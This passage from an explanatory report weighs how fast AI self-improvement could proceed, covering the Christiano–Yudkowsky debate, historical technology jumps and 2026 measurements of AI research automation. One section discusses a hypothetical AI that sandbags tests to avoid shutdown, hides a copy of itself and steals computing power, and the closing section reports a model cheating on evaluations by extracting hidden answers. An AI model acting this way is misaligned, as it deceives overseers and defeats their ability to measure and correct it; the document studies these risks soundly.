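The table extends the earlier example, a thousandfold gain through ten doublings, to larger and smaller gains per round.

| Gain per round | Rounds needed | One hour each | One day each | Three months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thousandfold | 1 | 1 hour | 1 day | 3 months |
| Double | 10 | 10 hours | 10 days | 2.5 years |
| 10% | 73 | 3 days | 10 weeks | 18 years |
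| 1% | 695 | 29 days | 1.9 years | 174 years |

Gains of 10% per round are enough for a hard takeoff if each round takes an hour, and even 1% comes close, but no gain is large enough if each round takes three months. The length of a round therefore matters more than whether each one produces a full doubling, provided the gains continue for as many rounds as needed.

For hour-long rounds to keep producing doublings, the AI would need improvements that take effect without a long training run. Changes to the surrounding software meet this condition, and short post-training runs might. Pre-training would fit in an hour only after the 2,160-fold gain in efficiency.

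The AI would also have to find out within the hour whether a change worked. This is easy when the change makes a program run faster, but much harder when it is meant to make the AI better at long research projects, because the obvious test is to wait for it to finish one. The AI could use shorter tests, but it might then get better at the tests without getting better at research.

Preparing the training data takes time too. According to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, companies use most of their research computing power to produce data and run internal experiments rather than for final training runs. A much faster final run would therefore leave most of the work in a round unchanged. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that the lack of human-made data above human level would slow an explosion but not stop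 it, because AI could produce better data itself.

Finally, there would have to be ten doublings left to find. An AI might double the efficiency of its software in the first hour by removing obvious waste and then find nothing comparable in the second. Nobody has shown that any of today's short rounds can produce ten doublings of general capability in a row.

### Testing many ideas at once

The science-fiction writer William Hertling made an early estimate of the length of a round in a 2014 blog post. He imagined an AI with 1,000 ideas for improving itself. Each idea needs ten hours of training, an hour of assessment and another hour to check that no other ability has got worse. If the AI tests its ideas one after another, it needs 12,000 hours, or about 1.4 years.

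The AI could finish in 12 hours if it tested all the ideas at the same time. Hertling argued that nobody would have enough computers to test a thousand versions at once, because the first such AI would need 10,000 computers just to run. His argument is less convincing now that researchers usually test ideas on small models and can run many of these tests together.

Even then, a full round would take longer than 12 hours, because each step has to wait for the one before. Two changes that work separately may not work together, so the AI has to test combinations. Findings from a small model may not hold for a large one, and many ideas only occur to researchers after they see the results of earlier experiments.

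Phil Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, builds this problem into the growth model in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). He shares Ho and Whitfill's objection that the standard equation puts no limit on parallel research. In his example, engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over, and no number of engineers could do that in ten minutes.

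His solution is to add "parallelization technology", meaning whatever allows researchers to divide up work, do it simultaneously and combine the results. One example is Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents. Useful research effort then depends on either the number of researchers or the ability to coordinate them, whichever is scarcer. There are three possible outcomes:

- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the standard model still holds.
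- If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology as a whole, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation can raise the growth rate but can't make it accelerate indefinitely.

Trammell expects AIs doing research to be easier to coordinate than human researchers. New copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and experimental records without training. This could produce a large jump in how many can usefully work together, but the number would still be finite. The copies also tend to share biases, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

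There is also a limit to how fast experiments can run, because many calculations need the result of an earlier one. In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue that some problems are inherently sequential, including mathematical reasoning and physical simulation. With more chips, a company can run more such calculations at once, but only faster chips or better methods can shorten each one. Training is partly sequential too, because each adjustment to a model's weights starts from the result of the previous one.

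Even a small share of work that must be done in sequence can rule out hour-long rounds. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) assumes that about 10% of scientific work consists of new insights that each depend on earlier ones. As with tasks that resist automation, this limits the speed-up to tenfold. The paper uses the limit to explain a forecast by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI could compress a century of biology into five to ten years. The 10% was not measured, but to shorten a three-month round to an hour, the sequential share could be no more than 0.05%.

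Nobody knows how much of AI research is sequential. Trammell says his new parameter has "barely been studied". He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem for a fixed time. If a thousand agents got little further than a hundred, adding millions more would do little to shorten a round.

### How fast growth would end

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that rounds of improvement can become arbitrarily short. If they can't, and each round still improves AI by about the same percentage, he expects self-improvement to go through three phases. Growth is faster than exponential while AI takes over the research and the rounds get shorter. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth is exponential but still very fast. It then levels off as AI approaches some limit.

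Suppose each round doubles capability, the first round takes 90 days, and each later round is 20% shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of one week. The rounds would reach that minimum after about 14 months and 12 doublings. Without a minimum, capability would become infinite on day 450. With the minimum, capability would have risen about 65,000-fold by that day and would keep doubling every week.

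Several kinds of limit could cause the levelling off. The best possible silicon chip may be far worse than physics allows, and the best possible neural network may be far worse than some other kind of algorithm. Training data may lack knowledge the AI needs, especially what people never write down. The first AI in the process may also have weaknesses that its successors inherit. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to learn about the world, and it couldn't predict every chaotic system. A hard takeoff would still be possible if the limit were well above human level, but not if it were only slightly above, because AI could then never go far beyond human level, however fast it improved.

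Growth over a finite period can't show which course AI is on. Suppose capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If this pattern continues, capability grows roughly as e<sup>0.05t²</sup>, with t in months. That is faster than exponential but never infinite, although the first three months look like the start of an explosion towards infinity. Whether growth becomes infinite depends on the whole future course of the process, and weak growth in one period can be followed by much stronger growth later. Ord still counts accelerating growth as some evidence for an explosion. He also suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times, since these show how quickly gains can build on each other.

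A process that never accelerates can also be dangerous. Ord notes that if AI just made research ten times as fast, each year would bring as much progress as humans alone would make in a decade.

### Which routes to a takeoff within hours remain

A takeoff within hours can't come from repeated rounds of new chips or of pre-training at its present length, because the first round alone would take too long. Fast thinking and millions of copies would shorten the planning of a training run but not the run itself. Pre-training now takes three months, but that could change. If automation is gradual, developers will have both the time and a reason to shorten it before AI reaches human level. For a takeoff within hours, they would have to cut it to an hour or so.

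Self-rewriting software could still lead to a hard takeoff if an AI can go far beyond human level by changing its surrounding software or by short post-training runs. The rounds could be short enough, but the gains would have to continue for much longer than Ord expects. His expectation is a judgement, since no experiment has settled how much such changes can achieve.

The spare-computers route could most easily happen fast enough for a hard takeoff, because copying a finished model onto more machines requires no training. The main uncertainty is how much ability the extra hardware adds, which doesn't depend on generation time. More chips could also shorten later training runs, except for the parts that have to happen in sequence.

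A single decisive insight could also take effect within hours if it improved an existing model. Even if it required training a new model, the AI might go from human level to far beyond it within hours, because a model's abilities change throughout training. A three-month training run could produce nothing remarkable until its final day.

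## Deciding whether weaker systems would give warning first

Nearly everyone agrees that weaker AI systems will come before very powerful ones. The weaker systems count as a warning sign only if they do something noticeable, and do it early enough for people to act. Christiano expects both, while Yudkowsky thinks nobody can rely on either. The two argued about this directly in September 2021, after Yudkowsky wrote a long reply to *Takeoff speeds*.

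### Why Christiano expects a warning

Christiano expects a slightly worse AI to come before AGI because somebody could make a great deal of money from it. If a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, somebody could probably have spent half as much six months earlier on an AI that merely transformed the world, and then made enormous profits for six months. He therefore expects people to see AGI coming and to invest heavily in it beforehand.

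Christiano applies similar reasoning to self-improvement. He expects AI progress to still be running at roughly a human pace when AI overtakes human researchers, because AI will then be only about as productive as they are. He guessed that AI would need about a year from that point to become twice as useful. In his dialogue with Yudkowsky, he asked why AI should overtake people only once it could double its ability in ten seconds. He argued that if one system could go foom in a day, a system built years earlier could have done it in a month, so the takeoff would have started then.

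This argument works only if somebody builds the slower system and uses it. Christiano said that a hard takeoff would be very likely if people refused to use AI for AI research, or couldn't, and then one day started. By then, the AI might be far better at research than it needed to be to help. He also said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if people had spent $100 billion on research in total and then spent $1 trillion in a single year. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano put the probability of a fast takeoff at about one third. Forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a similar estimate, a 69% chance of a slow takeoff by his test.

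Even a gradual takeoff might not give a long warning. Christiano sketched a scenario in which AI doubles the speed of all AI research, doubles it again six months later, and doubles it once more three months after that. If each doubling kept taking half as long as the one before, all the later doublings would happen within a year of the first. Anyone who waited until research had clearly become twice as fast would have less than a year to act. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares gradual but rapid progress to Mount Everest, whose slope is continuous but still very steep.

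A hard takeoff could also come after a long period of gradual progress. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel advised the Singularity Institute for AI, where Yudkowsky worked, but in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (Goertzel, 2010) he disputed its argument that an advanced AGI would probably have a hard takeoff and end badly for people unless its builders could prove that its design was friendly. Someone who rejects that argument can still think a hard takeoff is possible, and expect years of slowly improving systems before the first one that could start it. People could learn a lot from those systems about how advanced AI behaves, but they couldn't tell from the gradual improvement alone which system would be the dangerous one.

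### Why Yudkowsky thinks precursors may not help

Besides the almost critical pile of "one hour earlier", Yudkowsky had other examples of precursors that would have given little warning. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first successful aeroplane, but those prototypes weren't aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. The earlier versions lacked something the invention needed to work at all, so their results gave little idea of what was coming.

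Christiano replied that such jumps mostly happen where few people have been trying. The AI company DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the board game Go far better than earlier programs. Christiano attributed this to a large laboratory taking over from individual programmers, and thought the jump was equal to only a few years of ordinary progress. He expects companies to spend so much on AI before AGI arrives that no such easy gains will be left.

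Yudkowsky doubts that the money will go to the right methods. The Wright brothers' work was a tiny part of transport research, and the first nuclear reactor was a tiny part of military research. A company might likewise spend a billion dollars on the crucial method before anyone else had spent a hundred million on it. Byrnes's undiscovered algorithm would be such a method, because people would learn very little about it from heavy investment in language models.

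Neither of them has a good way to estimate how much earlier the precursors would come. Yudkowsky pointed out that humans went from being mediocre at improving their own ways of thinking to building AI in about 10,000 years, almost nothing in evolutionary time. He translated this into a gap of a month, or possibly an hour, between AI that is mediocre at self-improvement and AI that is great at it.

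*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* compares the timescale of evolution with that of AI. If 500 million years of animal evolution correspond to the history of AI since 1955, the seven million years between chimpanzees and humans correspond to about one year, and Yudkowsky's 10,000 years to roughly 12 hours. The post calls the comparison forced, and the result ranges from half a day to a year depending on which earlier stage counts as the precursor.

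### Steady measurements and sudden abilities

Even a measurement that rises steadily may not show when something important is about to happen. The same post describes a hypothetical AI whose IQ triples every year, although researchers can measure it only vaguely. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal reports an improvement on some test. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely. Once researchers find the right measure, they can see that the AI improved at the same rate throughout.

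Language models are a real example. Matthew Barnett, a reader of the post, pointed out that OpenAI's GPT models had mostly continued an existing trend in Penn Treebank perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The writer Gwern answered that nobody could have worked out from those scores when the models would become useful. Yudkowsky made the same objection. A trend line might show when a model will reach a certain score, but not when it will be able to invent a superweapon.

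Christiano replied that he was happy to predict gradual change in other measures, such as how much people pay for AI or how many jobs it does. He asked Yudkowsky to suggest a better measure if he didn't like these. That was a reasonable request, and Yudkowsky never named a measure that would look different well before a takeoff if his view was right. But Christiano's measures have a similar weakness, because revenue can rise smoothly for years and is useful as a warning only if somebody knows roughly how much AI will earn before it can start a takeoff.

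### Regulation and slow adoption

Yudkowsky expects the world economy to keep growing at about its usual rate until a superintelligence kills everyone. One of his reasons is that regulation holds back many industries more than a lack of inventions does. He argued that researchers could already design a vaccine in a day and that approval took up the rest of the time, so an AI that designed one in an hour would hardly speed anything up. An AI company might also have the technology for a true self-driving car but have to wait several years to sell it, whereas a dangerous AI would act without waiting for approval.

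Christiano thought it unlikely that every country would block AI from everything. He said AI could help produce factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors and mining equipment. In their dialogue, Yudkowsky and Christiano agreed that one possible test was whether AI would raise annual growth in world output to 10%, from the usual 3% or 4%. Yudkowsky said such growth would look like the beginning of Christiano's scenario. Christiano thought it very likely to happen before any catastrophe, but said it might come too late to help.

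Sales are also an imperfect sign. Yudkowsky noted that competing companies may earn much less from a product than it is worth to customers, so a big improvement in AI can have a small effect on revenue.

Slow adoption is not evidence for a sudden takeoff, though. A reader of *Heretical Thoughts on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, observed that barriers to adoption make large economic effects less likely but don't change the speed of AI progress. Such barriers therefore make a slow takeoff that hardly affects the economy more likely. In that case, people would have to look for warning signs in AI research, where a company can use its own systems without asking a regulator. The signs would appear earlier there, but fewer people could see them.

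### AI that hides its ability

An AI could also give no warning because it was hiding its abilities. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* describes an AI with an IQ of 200 that wants to destroy humanity and thinks it needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that could do it. Its IQ doubles every six months. If it expects people to switch it off when they learn how capable it is, its best plan is to appear less intelligent for a year. Outsiders would see a year of slower progress than usual, then a sudden jump.

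Yudkowsky accepted that before an AI could hide everything it did from its developers, another would be able to hide only 95% of what it did, though perhaps just two hours earlier. He argued that the weaker AI would do nothing suspicious because it would expect to get caught. An AI's skill at concealment could therefore improve gradually while its behaviour changed suddenly, when it became confident that nobody would notice.

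The argument assumes that an AI has a goal its developers would object to, understands that they would stop it, and can deliberately underperform on their tests without making them suspicious. An AI might well have such a goal before it was skilled enough to deceive its developers. It would also have to judge that skill correctly, since an overconfident AI would give itself away. Several companies train many models and run huge numbers of copies, so some attempts seem likely to fail before one succeeds. But if abilities were rising very quickly, the failures might come only hours or days before a success.

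Hiding also has drawbacks for the AI. If it pretends to be bad at AI research, it contributes less to that research, and the feedback loop runs more slowly. It could instead work in secret, as in one of Yudkowsky's scenarios, where an AI builds a hidden version of itself elsewhere on the internet and steals computing power for experiments. But the theft can leave traces, such as unexplained loads on other people's machines. No AI can hide abilities that earlier models have already shown, so signs that appear before AI can deceive its developers are more trustworthy than later ones.

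Developers may also have reasons to keep quiet. Yudkowsky suggested that a company with an impressive but incomplete system might hold it back to avoid unwelcome attention. Outsiders would then see no warning sign, even if the AI hid nothing.

### How often technology jumps ahead of its trend

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) tested the general claim that technology improves gradually. The researchers collected 21 case studies in which progress might have been sudden and measured 38 related trends, including the height of buildings and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. They called a jump "large" if it put a technology at least 100 years ahead of the earlier trend, and "robust" if they judged that it clearly departed from that trend.

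Suppose a machine's performance had been rising by two units a year, and five years after the last record of 600 units, a new machine reaches 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate, so the new machine is 95 years ahead of the trend. AI Impacts (2019) does not count a century's worth of progress at once as a jump if it follows a century without progress, because the technology has only caught up with the trend.

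Ten events produced large, robust jumps in 12 of the 38 trends (32%). One was the development of the first nuclear weapons. Explosive power per unit of weight had risen about fourfold in a thousand years, and then rose more than two-thousandfold in 1945.

The 32% is too high for technology in general, because the researchers deliberately looked for trends that might contain jumps. A separate check, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, found what looked like big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. Its guess was that about four of the 12, or 8% of all 50, would meet the stricter standard. On average, each of AI Impacts' trends had one large, robust jump per thousand years, or about a 1% chance per decade.

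Some of the details favour Christiano. *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, reports that jumps were more common in secondary features of a product, such as the size of a ship, than in how well it did its main job. None of the six trends that measured a product's main performance had a large jump, as one would expect if people keep improving the results they care about in small steps. The two AI trends in the survey, chess programs and image recognition, had no jump of even ten years' progress, although Grace adds that two trends aren't very many.

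Other details support Yudkowsky's view. Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, usually at extremely low temperatures. The highest temperature at which researchers had observed this rose by about 0.4 degrees a year for decades, and physicists understood the accepted theory to rule out anything above about 30 kelvin. In 1987, a new material superconducted at more than 90 kelvin, 140 years ahead of the trend. Grace also found that the rate of progress changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and that in 14 of those 15, at least one such change coincided with a jump. A sudden jump in AI could therefore be a sign that further progress will be faster, though she says this was a quick observation that needs checking.

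A jump can also have an obvious precursor. The transatlantic telegraph cable of 1866 carried messages at a speed more than 1,300 years ahead of trend, but an earlier cable had already worked for about a month in 1858. The first intercontinental missile cut the time to deliver a weapon from Moscow to New York from around 14 hours to 24 minutes. Grace thinks people could have predicted this by tracking rockets separately from aircraft. Rockets were improving faster, and a rocket powerful enough to cross the Atlantic had to be much faster than any plane.

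The survey is a poor guide to a hard takeoff because it measures jumps in years of earlier progress. Software efficiency in AI has roughly tripled each year, so a 243-fold improvement in one day would equal only five years of progress. AI Impacts requires ten years for even a moderate jump, so a hard takeoff could begin with a change that the survey would have left out. The size of a jump also depends on which trend it is measured against. The *Great Eastern*, a huge steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of a steady exponential trend, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of an accelerating one. If AI progress is already accelerating, a very fast takeoff might not break the trend.

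### Which picture fits progress since 2023

AI progress from 2023 to 2026 has looked more like what Christiano predicted. He expected poor programming assistants, then slightly better ones, which would speed up programming a great deal before AI became dangerous. AI has clearly become more useful to programmers in stages, even if Anthropic's engineers overestimated their fourfold gain. Investment has also risen enormously before anyone has built AGI, as he expected.

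Yudkowsky's expectations were much less definite. He said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex, OpenAI's programming model of 2021, stagnated for five years or made a massive leap within two. Because he allowed for such a wide range of outcomes, he gains less credit for whichever one happens than someone who predicted it.

The change in programming was still quick. It came with the 16-point rise that Cunningham and colleagues measured on their capability index, so usefulness can rise rapidly while a score rises steadily, which is part of what Yudkowsky was arguing.

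The evidence is less informative about the last stage. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* points out that Christiano expects steady growth, while Yudkowsky expects steady growth until everyone suddenly dies, so their predictions are the same for most of the time. They eventually agreed to bet on whether an AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Yudkowsky thought this only slightly more likely than Christiano did, so neither result could have been strong evidence for one theory over the other.

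Progress could be steady for years and then speed up suddenly because self-improvement became strong enough to sustain itself, because somebody found a new algorithm, or because companies started using AI for work they had kept it away from. According to the post, after a long period of gradual progress, people need positive evidence to believe that a huge jump is about to happen. This is a good reason to consider a sudden jump less likely than continued steady progress. But past progress doesn't show what an untried algorithm could do. The highest temperature at which any known material superconducts rose slowly for 75 years and then tripled.

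### How much time each sign would allow

In an older forecast, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson estimated how long the approach to AGI would last, measured from when AI could do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks to when it could do all of them. Assuming that AGI arrives by 2100, he gave about a 10% chance that this would take less than three months, 25% that it would take less than a year and 50% that it would take less than three years. He called the first figure especially uncertain.

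When he counted only tasks in AI research, the chance of going from 20% to 100% in less than a year fell to about 10%. He expects AI to automate its own research before the rest of the economy, so watching AI research would probably give an earlier warning than watching economic growth.

In the table, lead time means the time between a clear sign and the takeoff. The entries are rough judgements based on the arguments above, and several would be shorter if developers kept the sign secret.

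| Kind of takeoff | Sign it would give | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Soft takeoff across the economy | World output grows by 10% in a year because of AI | Probably years |
| AI gradually takes over AI research | Research runs twice as fast as it would without AI | Less than a year, if each doubling takes half as long as the last |
| Self-improvement crosses a threshold | Each improvement leads to nearly one more | Hours to years, depending on how fast the feedback strengthens and whether anyone can measure it |
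| Companies start using AI for research after holding back | Very capable AI that nobody uses for research | As long as they hold back, but possibly no notice of when they will stop |
| AI takes over spare computers | Far more suitable hardware than a capable AI needs | Possibly years for the danger, but minutes or hours for the event |
| Somebody finds a much better algorithm | A new kind of AI does surprisingly well on small problems | Two years at most on Byrnes's estimate, and possibly almost none |
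| AI hides its ability | Weaker systems try to hide theirs and fail, or computing power goes missing | Unknown, and perhaps only hours |

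## Reading the indicators that exist in 2026

If a takeoff comes from automated AI research, the earliest signs should appear inside the companies doing that research. Those companies and a few outside groups now publish measurements of it. The latest, from November 2026, suggest that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic considerably, but not nearly enough for a hard takeoff.

### What an indicator would have to measure

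An observer would want to know how much AI research is automated, how fast AI is improving, and how long each round of improvement takes. These measures don't always change together. A company could automate nearly all its research but progress only slightly faster because experiments held it back, or it could speed up just by buying more chips.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics for companies, governments and independent researchers to track. They include:

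- tests of AI on research tasks, and randomised trials that compare AI with people
- staff surveys, and records of how researchers spend their time
- the number of researchers, what a company uses its computing power for, and the share of research spending that goes on capital instead of wages
- the high-stakes decisions in which AI takes part, the permissions it has, the errors that human reviewers miss, and cases in which AI subverts the research

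Chan, Padarath and colleagues think the metrics are most useful together, because each has weaknesses that others can make up for. For example, more use of AI in high-stakes decisions might be harmless by itself but worrying if defects in AI's work were also increasing. Cunningham and colleagues would also like companies to publish how fast their algorithms become more efficient and what share of technical advances AI produces. Ord proposes that companies report their generation times, which would show how long each round takes.

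Companies already publish some of these indicators. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI have both reported on how productive their staff are and how they use AI in research. OpenAI has also reported how quickly it runs experiments and how often people have to step in. Neither company has proposed a level of these metrics at which it would limit automation.

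### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits in early 2025. This measures who wrote the code, and a company can produce much more code without making its research much faster. If writing code takes up 30% of a researcher's time and AI does 80% of that instantly, the whole job takes 76% as long as before, which makes the researcher about 1.3 times as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that code review has already become the constraint at Anthropic, because people can't check code as fast as Claude writes it.

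Another Anthropic figure is closer to what an observer needs. In September 2026, the company said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development. Chan and colleagues describe this as work that AI completes by itself with only high-level human supervision, and report that the share rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. The rise is striking, but Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The figure also doesn't show how important the work was. If Claude led the easiest quarter of it, the pace of research could still depend on people.

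In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it meant a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI based this judgement on its own measurements. According to the news site Help Net Security, people still had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully. OpenAI's next target is an AI researcher by March 2028.

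Both companies have a stake in these numbers. A high share of automated research advertises their products and impresses investors, and Anthropic was preparing to go public. But a company may also want to avoid a number high enough to require expensive safety measures, so its errors could go in either direction.

AI agents have done less well on complete research projects. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, but they suggest that running the experiments is no longer the hard part for AI.

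Chan and colleagues describe an automated system that came up with ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a major conference. They also report that AI has beaten human experts on one problem in AI safety research. But GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

### How long a task AI can finish

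METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR measures length by how long a skilled person needs for the task, so an AI with a two-hour time horizon may take only minutes to finish a task that takes a person two hours.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a time horizon of 214 minutes on the tasks METR was using in January 2026. In spring 2026, METR found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, this was at the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. A better model would therefore have received much the same score.

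Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published results from a new set of METR tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026). The set includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, whose length METR partly had to estimate, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) relays a report in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

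If this trend continues, the time horizon would reach a month of human work (at 40 hours a week) after about seven months and a year of human work after about 20 months. That would be very fast progress, but it isn't clearly an acceleration, because estimates of the doubling time differ by more than any recent change in speed. METR's earlier chart showed a doubling about every four months, while its *Time Horizon 1.1* of January 2026 put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days.

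The new set of tasks also shows where AI is still weak. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America lists choosing a research direction as another task where success is hard to check. A model could therefore have a long time horizon on programming tasks and still have poor judgement about what to program.

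The success rate also matters, because someone who wants to hand over a project and never look at it again needs a rate well above 50%. In March 2026, the best figure Chan, Padarath and colleagues could give for an 80% success rate was one hour and ten minutes.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam compares these results with data from inside AI companies. From June to October 2026, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario predicted. Naam concludes that tests with clear right answers leave out most of what makes real work difficult.

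His comparison is a good reason to distrust forecasts that extend METR's chart straight to automated research. But people choose which tasks to give an AI, and they probably give it harder ones as it improves, so success on real work can look flat while ability rises. The data also come mainly from OpenAI and partly from Google, because Anthropic has not published comparable figures.

### How fast capability is growing

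Epoch AI's Capabilities Index measures the pace of progress more directly. Epoch AI reports that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. It links the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and to more use of reinforcement learning. It also found that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024.

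The pace of progress almost doubled when AI could do very little AI research. Anyone who sees a similar jump today has to rule out an ordinary cause, such as a better training method, before attributing it to recursive self-improvement.

The acceleration may also be narrower than the index suggests. Epoch AI found acceleration in three of the four capability measures it examined, all three concentrated in programming and mathematics. The fourth measure, based on WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. That test gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers may not have trained their models for such conditions. Epoch AI adds that it had only about a year of earlier data for this test, so it could easily have missed a change.

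Two versions of the same index can give different results for the same model. Anthropic calculates its own version of Epoch AI's index, probably from a larger set of internal tests. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that outside estimates put Claude Mythos Preview on trend on Epoch AI's version, while on Anthropic's it represented about six months of progress in two months. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's version has more programming and agent tasks. He would watch that version most closely because those skills matter more for starting a feedback loop.

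### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough attempt so far to find out whether AI is speeding up its own development. Anthropic's rules set a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is met if the company observes or expects overall progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if the cause is plausibly AI rather than more computing power or other inputs.

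In August 2026, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached this point. It invited METR to check, according to Luisa Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement). METR's staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of Claude for the work.

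METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main evidence was Anthropic's version of the capability index, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

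The result depends partly on how METR did the analysis. Other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible reasons why including all developers changed the result. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its competitors' are.

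METR then looked for the cause and was confident that it was not faster growth in Anthropic's training compute. Rodriguez says new staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. METR's best guess, which it considered very uncertain, was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI alone sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7.

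Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. Anthropic wrote in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The estimate of 1.9 is too close to the threshold, and its interval too wide, to settle which view is right. It is still strong evidence of some acceleration, because even the low end of the interval is well above 1.

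The assessment also helps interpret the claim that Claude leads 26% of the research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that people at Anthropic told METR research advances mainly with AI's help and not through fully autonomous contributions. The 26% figure therefore doesn't mean that a quarter of the progress would continue without the researchers, though there were some signs that autonomous work would soon matter more.

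A doubled pace also does not show that progress would keep accelerating without more people or chips. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the feedback was still well below the strength needed for that. METR saw no evidence that limits in algorithms, computing power or data would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about these obstacles several times and had little confidence in this conclusion.

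METR's work also gives some evidence about the time per round. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the data included three unreleased models. One finished training in July, one in August or September, and one in September or October. That is a new model every month or two, while a large pre-training run can take three months or more. But a company can train several models at once, and some may share the same pre-training, so the dates alone don't show how long Anthropic needs to go from one model to a successor that the first model helped build.

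### How the measurements go wrong

In a 2026 evaluation, METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting a fault in the test or using a forbidden method. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. METR could count a cheated task as a failure, count it as a success or exclude it, and found that the time horizon depended heavily on this choice. Any undetected cheating makes the estimate too high under all three rules.

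**Recognising a test.** A model that realises it is being tested may behave differently than it would in ordinary use, for instance by hiding its ability. OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw chain of thought, the text the model writes while reasoning. That text may show that a model has noticed the test, but a model could also notice without writing it down.

**Self-reports.** In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company by the same factor.

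In a separate survey by METR (2026), technical workers estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable a year later, and they expected this to rise to 2.5 times by March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier research in which people had overestimated how much AI helped them.

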